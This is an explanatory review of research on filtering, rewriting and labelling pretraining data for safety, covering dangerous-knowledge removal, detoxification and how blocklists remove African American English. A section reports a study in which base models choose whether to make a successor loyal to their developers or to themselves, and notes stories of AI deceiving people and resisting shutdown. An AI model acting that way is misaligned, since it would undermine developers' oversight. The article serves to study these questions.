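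The last step combines a new kind of training data with a new way of choosing words. In another comparison, a standard model trained on the tags only during fine-tuning had a rate of about 30 percent, against about 8 percent for a model trained on them during pretraining. Maini and colleagues conclude that the tags need to be included from the start. But the second model also seems to have been trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which had already lowered the rate to 20 percent without any tags, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from when the tags were introduced.

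*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on timing. The team, which overlaps with SafeLM's, trained models of the same size on safe pages alone and added the rewritten, refusing and tagged text after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training, or never. Starting at 0 percent generally worked best with Safe Beam Search, but with ordinary decoding the safest base models started at 20 or 60 percent. An earlier start also meant training on more of the added text, but more of it didn't always make a model safer, so quantity can't fully explain the results.

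### Why the safest text might do worse

The most surprising result in the table is the increase from 38.8 to 43.8 percent when the model read only pages with a score of 0. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. Their argument fits Li and colleagues' results with 4chan posts. In the follow-up by Sam and colleagues, the model trained only on safe pages was again the least safe base model under ordinary decoding. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but it isn't independent confirmation because some of the same people ran the follow-up with the same data.

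The model may instead have done worse because it lost text that discusses harmful topics, not the harmful text itself. Keeping only pages with a score of 0 removes far more than abuse. It could exclude a report on a fraud trial or a guide for parents on preventing suicide, which could easily score 3. Such pages often explain why something is dangerous. Removing only pages that scored 4 or 5 would have helped test this and been closer to what a sensible developer would do.

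The test also measures willingness more than knowledge. A language model judged whether each answer carried out the harmful request, but it wasn't told to check whether the answer would work. A model that had never read about explosives could still fail the test by making up a recipe. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether deleting dangerous instructions keeps a model from giving instructions that work.

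Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed, but the evidence on whether rewriting preserves facts is mixed. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Maini and colleagues' model scored 34.6 percent when trained on only the safest pages and 33.0 percent when the rewritten ones were added. In Sam and colleagues' tests, the score rose from 6.0 percent with safe pages alone to 12.7 percent for a model trained with the added text from the start.

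### Does SafeLM refuse too much?

A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing anything that sounds dangerous, including harmless questions such as how to kill a computer process. Maini and colleagues contradict themselves on whether safety pretraining makes models less helpful in this way. They mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction, but write in their results section that safety pretraining doesn't seem to have this effect, and in the caption of the chart there that helpfulness stayed the same or improved.

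They tested 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. If a model refused 20 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points. The effect may also depend on the decoding method. Sam and colleagues found that on everyday requests, models given the added text early complied slightly more often under ordinary decoding but refused slightly more often under Safe Beam Search. SafeLM reaches its lowest attack success rate with Safe Beam Search, so it probably over-refuses slightly in that setting.

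### Making abuse polite

SafeLM's rewriting is supposed to change what a page conveys, from promoting something to explaining it. A method called HSPD, published in April 2026, tries to keep the meaning and remove only the toxicity. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, asked a language model to rewrite hateful posts. At each word, they compared its predictions with those of a small model trained on hate speech, and lowered the scores of words that the hateful model especially favored. They generated 18 versions of each post and kept the one with the best combined score:

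score = ½ (1 − toxicity) + ½ (similarity to the original)

Treatment lowered the toxicity probability of GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, from 0.54 to 0.18. The headline result, a fall from 0.42 to 0.18, instead compares the treated model with the best competing methods. However, the same classifier chose the rewrites and graded the output, and the treated model's writing became more repetitive.

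Shao and colleagues present HSPD as a way to clean a corpus before pretraining, but they tested it only by fine-tuning existing models on 640 short rewritten texts. Those models had already been trained on ordinary web text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model were never trained on the originals, or whether the method is affordable for trillions of tokens.

The scoring formula can also favour a polite version of a conspiracy theory over one that rejects it. The polite version, with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.9, would score 0.90, while the rejection, with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.7, would score 0.825. One published rewrite replaces an antisemitic slur with "Jews" but keeps the claim that they have taken control. Another turns an obscene complaint about foreigners into a statement that foreigners don't bother the writer. A toxicity classifier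 may give both rewrites low scores, although the first preserves the prejudice and the second reverses what the person said.

### Stories about AI

Developers can also keep harmful text and add good examples. Tice and colleagues did this for text about AI. They hypothesized that a model asked to act as an AI assistant draws on its training text about AI systems, including science fiction in which they deceive people and resist being switched off. In one test question, the model must choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table gives the share of bad choices by base models, before any post-training.

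| Pretraining text | Questions with matching added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| With stories of badly behaved AI added | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| With most text about AI removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| With stories of well-behaved AI added | 9 percent | 6 percent |

Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than deletion, but deletion also helped. SafeLM's result with the safest pages may therefore not generalize. The two experiments differ in many ways. For example, Tice and colleagues replaced the deleted text to keep the corpus the same size.

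The added documents were close to the test questions, with about 2,800 documents for each matching question. The improvement on the other questions suggests that the model learned more than a set of answers, although the same AI model wrote both sets of questions. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 percent of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with the finished model making bad choices two percentage points more often. The method lowered average performance on seven benchmarks by two to four points. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well in a long task.

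### Whose words remain

Rewriting puts one model's habits into a large part of the corpus. SafeLM's 100 billion rewritten tokens equal a sixth of the 600 billion in Sam and colleagues' training runs, and all of them came from Llama 3.1 8B writing for schoolchildren. Llama's account of lynching as a failure of understanding and respect is one interpretation, and a mild one. A historian might stress that mobs killed openly because courts rarely punished them. If thousands of rewritten pages about racism contained similar interpretations, models trained on them would learn a view of history that nobody had checked. False alarms make this worse, since a harmless page that scores 1 by mistake is also rewritten as a lesson with warnings.

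Rewriting also turns people's own accounts into commentary about them. Suppose a woman describes on a forum, with plenty of swearing, the night she left a violent husband. Llama might turn her post into a podcast script that explains domestic violence to 12-year-olds. The script could keep the facts but would lose her way of telling them, and the published instructions include no format for the original speaker's own account. A count of how often the corpus mentions abused women might show no loss. HSPD would keep her post in the first person, but Shao and colleagues concede that it can weaken tone, sarcasm and emotional intensity.

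Labelling a post leaves its text unchanged. But if the classifier marked the post as toxic because of swearing, a model trained with that label would still learn to avoid writing the way the post's author does.

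## Removing dangerous knowledge rather than offensive language

A virology paper can be polite, accurate and useful to vaccine researchers, and still contain details that would help somebody make a biological weapon. A toxicity classifier isn't designed to flag those details. Developers who worry about such papers want to remove a capability from the model, so the tone of the text doesn't matter to them. They judge a filter by whether the model gets dangerous questions wrong even when it doesn't refuse to answer, rather than by how rarely it writes abuse, which is the test for a toxicity filter.

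Removing dangerous knowledge would be especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Refusals are fragile in such models. Further training on school mathematics was enough to weaken SafeLM's, and developers can't recall a model once people have copies. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses.

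### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a large public test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, facts about virology, gene editing and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless on their own but related to what a weapon-maker would need.

The filter in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* has two stages. The first is a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to the project's blog post. A language model drew up the list from 24,453 biology documents. About nine in ten pages contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the corpus. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the remaining pages and deletes those that seem to contain proxy knowledge, so a food-safety page that mentions pathogens twice can stay in the corpus. The classifier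 used 0.83 percent as much compute as training the model.

The training text for the "strong filter" model skipped the second stage and excluded every page that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the main corpus and 9.36 percent of a more specialized collection used for the last 50 billion tokens. The "weak filter" model used the classifier only on that last collection, where it reduced the share removed to 4.96 percent. The classifier thus rated nearly half of what the strong filter deleted there as acceptable, but O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little.

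The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the options and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each answer. Here the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, but less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

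Filtering had only minor effects on general ability, which the researchers measured with tests of common sense, reading and school subjects, including high-school and college biology. However, the unfiltered model had only modest dangerous knowledge. The researchers trained it only until it scored about 50 percent on the standard WMDP-Bio test, where random guessing would score 25 percent.

### How long the ignorance lasts

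The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on proxy biology documents. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards. Further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore any of the knowledge in the filtered models.

The test ended at 10,000 steps, which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat as roughly the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that this would cost less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding suitable text may be the bigger obstacle, and point out that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. However, that figure includes the cost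 of writing the exam questions, and much of the proxy text comes from published papers. Text with truly dangerous details should be harder to obtain, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defense withstood the combination of further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may need more help understanding the paper than finding it, and AI agents now routinely search the web. A company that hosts its own model could use the model's ability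 to draw on supplied text by connecting it to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users.

### Hiding words instead of deleting pages

A filter that deletes whole pages also deletes the harmless text on them. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one of their examples, a page about growing vegetables in water has a sentence that mentions E. coli and salmonella. A document filter must keep that sentence or delete the whole page, but a token filter can hide just the medical words.

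Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In the milder one, the model still reads the medical words, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. In the stricter one, a placeholder replaces the words. Both also catch medical passages on pages mostly about something else. A model can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. GPT-2 picked up some French from quotations in English pages, although its developers had tried to train it only on English.

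Rathi and Radford compared the two approaches by training models with 521 million parameters and filtering between 3 and 50 percent of the tokens. When both approaches worsened predictions of medical text by the same amount, token filtering consistently worsened predictions of biology papers less. Biology was the subject closest to medicine that they wanted the models to retain.

They also trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and both methods became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion, an unfiltered model needed only a seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as the model trained with the strict token filter. For document filtering, it needed about a thirtieth. In this set-up, the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size:

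1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 21 million

1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million

At predicting medical text, the token-filtered model was about as good as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as good as an unfiltered one with 330 million. The first comparison is uncertain because 21 million is well below the smallest size in the experiment. Predicting text is also a slightly unfair measure, since token filtering directly removes training on predicting medical words.

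Exam questions don't have that problem. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest models scored near chance with either kind of filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. The token-filtered models misused medical words in their written answers, one of which included the statement that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The method depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted a small share of them, filtering became much less effective. Hiding more tokens can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also makes the model worse at everything else.

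Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much further training on medical papers a model needed after each method to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. They also tested two additions to document filtering. One was unlearning, which tries to disrupt medical knowledge after pretraining. The other was suppression, which follows every 50th pretraining step with a step that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents.

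| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter and unlearning | Document filter and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The figures are in millions of tokens. At the largest size, token filtering took about twice as much training to undo as document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, the strict version took almost nine times as much. Suppression lasted far longer than any of the others, but biology performance fell somewhat.

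All these amounts are tiny compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The difference may come mostly from what was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their vocabulary and style, which wouldn't help it much with exam questions.

### What developers disclose

Several large developers now mention filtering out dangerous knowledge, but they publish little about how they do it. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for its 2025 open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes this statement and also reports that Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's coauthors, complained that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*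 is no more specific, describing more than 10 trillion tokens of text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety".

O'Brien and colleagues list Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that have mentioned filtering for harmful content. They found that none had said precisely what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result. Older reports were often just as vague, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey.

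In an experiment published by Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop on the other tests. They call this a 33 percent reduction because guessing scores 25 percent, so the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance. The effect is real but small, and the model scored only slightly above chance even without filtering.

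The experiment also showed that classifier tests can be misleading. A large model given written instructions did best on artificial test documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second step to a smaller trained classifier, the combined filter slightly raised scores on the harmful questions. They suggest that real web pages may differ too much from the artificial documents.

Anthropic doesn't seem to rely on its strongest models lacking dangerous knowledge. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, which would be of little use if the underlying model couldn't do those tasks.

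Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) discloses more about what the company did not filter. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI filtered its pretraining text for sexually explicit and similar content, personal data and duplicates, but left filtering for particular harms to future models. It relies instead on post-training, after which Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests. Because the weights are public, other people can try to remove those refusals with further training.

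The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). In a comparison Moonshot published, the model solved 81 percent of the tasks in the company's own hacking test, while a similar version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

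However, this probably isn't a test of pretraining filters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, so the cuts most likely came after K3 had learned from its original corpus. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

### Why removal might work better for knowledge

SafeLM's makers found that training only on the safest pages could make a model less safe, and Li and colleagues got some benefit from adding 4chan posts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results apply to propensities, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. A model can assemble an insult from words found all over the web, but not a long laboratory procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas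 of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of the SafeLM team's models, and the filtered ones didn't consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones. This fits their explanation, but SafeLM's test mainly measured willingness to help, while WMDP-Bio measures knowledge. Toxicity filters also reduced abusive output from base models, as intended. The mixed results mostly concern models after post-training, and the *Deep Ignorance* models had no instruction tuning.

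The explanation also depends on the dangerous facts appearing in relatively few documents, which is plausible for specialized virology. Even then, a filter may have to catch nearly all of those documents, because a model can often learn a fact from about 20 mentions, as with the constellations in Merullo and colleagues' study. A filter that catches 98 percent of the pages containing a fact would miss 20 pages if there were 1,000, but only one if there were 50.

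Even a perfect filter can't remove knowledge that a model can infer from the remaining text. Maiwald and colleagues studied this in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones still improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, apparently by learning from other proteins. Filtering did most of its measurable damage to predictions for a single family of viruses, and almost none for some others. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even for the largest model.

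Filtering had a larger effect in bigger models in both the medical and the protein experiments. But the largest models in those experiments had 1.8 and 3 billion parameters, and *Deep Ignorance* tested only one size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much more capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Such a model might also deduce a fact that its developers had removed from what it learned in an ordinary textbook, and a recall test on a small base model would not reveal this.

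## How blocklists and classifiers remove African American English

Toxicity filters, unlike filters for dangerous knowledge, react mostly to wording, and they often flag one community's ordinary wording as abuse. The best-documented case is African American English (AAE), a family of English varieties that many Black Americans speak. AAE has its own grammar, in which "he be driving" means that he drives regularly and "he at home" is a complete sentence. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that AAE has more than 30 million speakers, but AAE is very rare in C4 and other corpora.

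Filtering can cause a shortage of African American English (AAE) in training data when annotators label AAE as offensive, a classifier learns from their labels, and a developer filters a corpus with the classifier. The resulting model may then handle AAE badly. A blocklist can have the same effect without annotators or a classifier.

### From annotators to classifiers

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets labeled by crowd-workers. They estimated how closely each tweet resembled African American English (AAE) with a detector that had learned typical AAE words from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely annotators were to label it "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35).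 Correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14, so the annotators seem to have objected more to rough language than to hatred.

These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. The tweets in the smaller collection were found using terms from a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets may have been ruder than most. To test whether the labels depended on what annotators assumed about the writer, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of workers label the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

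| What the workers knew | "Could offend someone" | "Offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Likely dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Author's likely race | 30.1 | 18.0 |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly changed whether the workers themselves took offense. Since the tweets were identical, some of the labels must depend on assumptions about the writer. But the workers may also have become more lenient to avoid looking prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also doesn't establish what AAE speakers would find offensive, since three-quarters of the workers were white.

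Toxicity labels also vary with annotators' own views. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. According to Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the same people were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. A filter using a classifier trained on their labels would tend to keep anti-Black abuse and remove text written in AAE.

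Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly labeled 46.3 percent of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, and 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. The second wrongly labeled 26.0 percent of AAE tweets and 4.5 percent of white-aligned tweets as abusive, again counting only harmless tweets. Overall accuracy hid this disparity, because the first classifier was right about 94.3 percent of all AAE tweets and only 87.5 percent of white-aligned ones. The 46.3 and 94.3 percent figures can both be true only if annotators labeled at least 87 percent of the AAE tweets in that test set as offensive, so the classifier could do well by treating the dialect itself as a sign of offense.

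The bias carried over to other tweets. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7 percent probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5 percent for white-aligned tweets. Sap and colleagues also compared people who had reported their own race and found a smaller gap, with averages of 20.0 percent for Black authors and 13.5 percent for white authors. That comparison doesn't rely on the dialect detector, but it assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, which nobody had checked.

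The Perspective API had similar problems. In 2019 it gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06, although AAE speakers understand the first sentence as harmless. Jigsaw has since updated the service, so these scores may have changed. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which four classifiers correctly classified only about 18 to 40 percent of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, but almost all sentences containing harmless swearing. They attribute the difference to training data that contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

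### C4's list of bad words

Google took C4's blocklist from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. The list contains slurs, including one that some Black speakers use affectionately among themselves. It also contains "porn" and "sex", so the filter removes articles on sex education.

For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist to see what it removed. The list cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million (7.6 percent) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21 percent). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens each, more than three times the average for the pages that stayed.

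Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The other 69 percent of pages weren't necessarily harmless, because a group of pages about politics can include racist rants.

Of the identity terms checked, those for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "lesbian", were the most likely to be removed. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed pages, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the sampled pages were ones the list's makers would have wanted to remove, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

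The differences between dialects were even larger. Dodge and colleagues used the same detector as Sap and colleagues to assign each page to its most likely variety of English. The blocklist removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of pages in white-aligned English and 7.2 percent of the rest.

These rates leave out losses from C4's other filters. C4 keeps a page only if a language detector assigns at least a 99 percent probability that it's in English, and *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) notes that common language detectors are more likely to mistake AAE for another language. Dodge and colleagues compared two versions of C4 that had both already been through this step, so any AAE it removed was missing from both.

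### A million pages before and after

Suppose a corpus has a million pages, of which 0.1 percent are in AAE and the rest are divided roughly as in C4. Applying the removal rates from Dodge and colleagues gives:

| Variety | Pages before | Removed | Pages after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 1,000 | 420 | 580 | 0.100 percent | 0.062 percent |
| Hispanic-aligned | 1,200 | 384 | 816 | 0.120 percent | 0.087 percent |
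| White-aligned | 977,800 | 60,624 | 917,176 | 97.78 percent | 97.87 percent |
| Other | 20,000 | 1,440 | 18,560 | 2.00 percent | 1.98 percent |

AAE pages now make up 580 of the 937,132 remaining pages, or 0.062 percent. Their share falls by 38 percent, slightly less than their number does, because the whole corpus shrinks too. If a second filter had the same removal rates and its errors were independent of the first filter's, the share would drop to 0.038 percent.

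A developer could easily overlook this because only 420 of the 62,868 removed pages are in AAE. Someone who read 100 of the removed pages, chosen at random, would have about an even chance of finding none in AAE.

### AAE in open corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same detector on 12 open corpora and, for comparison, on FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. The table shows some of the results.

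| Corpus | Pages labeled AAE |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009 percent |
| RedPajama | 0.007 percent |
| FineWeb | 0.03 percent |
| C4 | 0.07 percent |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11 percent |
| Dolma | 0.12 percent |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18 percent |

Apart from FineWeb-Edu, the corpora have AAE shares of 0.007 to 0.18 percent. Deas and colleagues note that the most strictly filtered corpus has the smallest share and that a lightly filtered one, RedPajama-v2, has the largest. But the corpora also draw on different sources, and some of the estimates are rough. For RedPajama-v2, the margin of error is 0.09 percentage points, and the page counts published beside the estimate work out to 0.39 percent, about twice the stated share. The shares also don't closely match how much toxicity filtering each corpus received. Dolma's developers used a toxicity classifier, yet its AAE share is about four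 times that of FineWeb, whose developers relied on a list of adult websites and general quality rules.

Some of the text labeled AAE is song lyrics rather than everyday language. About 12 percent of the AAE pages in C4, and nearly 15 percent in the version without the blocklist, shared a sequence of at least eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics. Some short matches will be coincidences, but the method also misses lyrics with different spelling. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but they are a poor guide to how someone would ask a chatbot a practical question.

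Deas and colleagues also had three AAE speakers with training in linguistics or language technology judge 1,054 pages from C4. The annotators judged that 51 percent of the pages they thought contained AAE in the final corpus were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by humans, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). The annotators judged 24.5 percent of the AAE pages to reinforce stereotypes and 28.9 percent to be inappropriate for a model to write. The figure for stereotypes is unreliable because the annotators agreed no more often than chance would predict. Both problems were more common without the blocklist, so the list removed some bad portrayals of AAE along with the good ones.

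Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen, including an English-language detector and Dolma's toxicity classifier, gave the AAE pages lower average scores, which made those pages more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that use Wikipedia as their model of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains so little AAE. The test compared average scores without applying each developer's actual threshold, so it didn't measure removal rates.

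### A detector that is often wrong

All these counts depend on a detector that was trained on tweets and works badly on web pages. Deas and colleagues compared the detector's confidence scores with their annotators' judgments.

| Detector's probability of AAE | C4 pages | Pages where annotators saw AAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7 percent |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3 percent |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7 percent |
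| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9 percent |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0 percent |

Weighted by the number of pages, only about 42 percent of the pages in this table contain AAE. The detector is least accurate on the pages it labels AAE with the most confidence. It is based on words, not grammar, so a list of search terms full of rappers' names can score higher for AAE than a real conversation. The annotators also found Hawaiian Creole among the pages it had labeled AAE.

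If the same error rate held for all the C4 pages that the detector labeled AAE, the true share would be closer to 0.03 percent than 0.07 percent. But the detector must also miss some AAE, and nobody has measured how much.

The errors especially weaken the test of 16 filters. Deas and colleagues used only pages with a probability of 0.8 or more, and in C4 just 30 percent of such pages contained AAE. Some of the filters may therefore have scored the "AAE" pages lower because many were junk. Similarly, the 42 percent removal rate may partly measure how often the blocklist removes lyrics sites. But Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool that detects 17 grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "he at home". All 17 were less common in C4 with the blocklist than without it, which is better evidence that the list removes real AAE.

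### What detoxification did to GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied the effect on the model in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four detoxification methods to a finished GPT-2 model rather than filtering a pretraining corpus. Only one of the methods works by changing the training data.

| Method | How it works | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
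| DAPT | Trains the model further on non-toxic comments | Before use |
| PPLM | A toxicity classifier adjusts the model's internal state | During writing |
| GeDi | A second, smaller model changes the word probabilities | During writing |
| Output filtering | Picks the least toxic of ten continuations | After writing |

All four relied on comments with Jigsaw's toxicity labels. Xu and colleagues then measured the models' perplexity on non-toxic tweets in AAE, on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss:

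perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Detoxification raised perplexity on all the tweets, but more on those in African American English and those that mentioned minorities. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets mentioning minorities. Loss therefore increased by 0.74 on the white-aligned tweets and about twice as much, 1.46, on those mentioning minorities. Output filtering had no effect on perplexity because it doesn't change the model's probabilities.

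The gap grew with the strength of every detoxification method that changes perplexity. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on AAE was about three times as high as on white-aligned English. With GeDi at the strongest setting in the comparison, it was nearly 400 times as high. That makes the model useless for AAE, but few developers would choose such a setting, so the trend across methods is more relevant.

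Crowd-workers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 AAE and 50 white-aligned prompts with those of the original GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations of AAE prompts were less fluent and strayed further from the topic. In one case, a story about a man disrespecting a woman continued with "in heaven and wanted to be with him".

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels, which associate AAE and minority groups with toxicity. Some of it probably comes instead from the mismatch between their training data, which came from comments on news sites, and their test data, which came from Twitter. AAE tweets may differ more from such comments than white-aligned tweets do. Training another copy of GPT-2 on a random selection of comments, including toxic ones, would have distinguished between the two explanations, at least for DAPT. Still, Welbl and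 colleagues found the same pattern when they filtered the pretraining text itself.

### How much of today's gap comes from filtering

Current models still handle African American English worse than standard English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared how models handle the two, using pairs of texts with the same meaning, and found differences at every stage of building and using a model.

The first difference arises when software splits text into tokens. AAE tweets needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions. This hardly seems to matter, because splitting the text into single characters instead widened the accuracy gap in five of the nine models and narrowed it in four.

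The pretrained base models predicted AAE less well than standard English. On reasoning problems, their loss was about 0.56 higher for the AAE version, so they typically gave the correct next token 43 percent less probability. Yang also calculated how training on each text would adjust a model. The adjustments for the AAE and standard versions of one problem were less alike (a similarity of 0.35) than those for two unrelated problems in standard English (0.57). Deleting 15 percent of the characters at random had about the same effect as switching to AAE. These results are less bad than they sound, because a model learns wording as well as meaning, so different wording should lead to different adjustments.

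The results for post-training were less clear. Yang tested ten reward models, which score answers so that a chatbot can learn which ones people prefer. Most favored one dialect, but which one depended on the task, and the effects were small. Models were about 3 percentage points less accurate on the AAE versions of the reasoning problems, a larger drop than random typing errors or translation into other languages caused.

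Yang didn't train any models, so the study can't show which stage causes the gap or how much of it comes from filtering. All the models were trained on corpora that their developers had already filtered.

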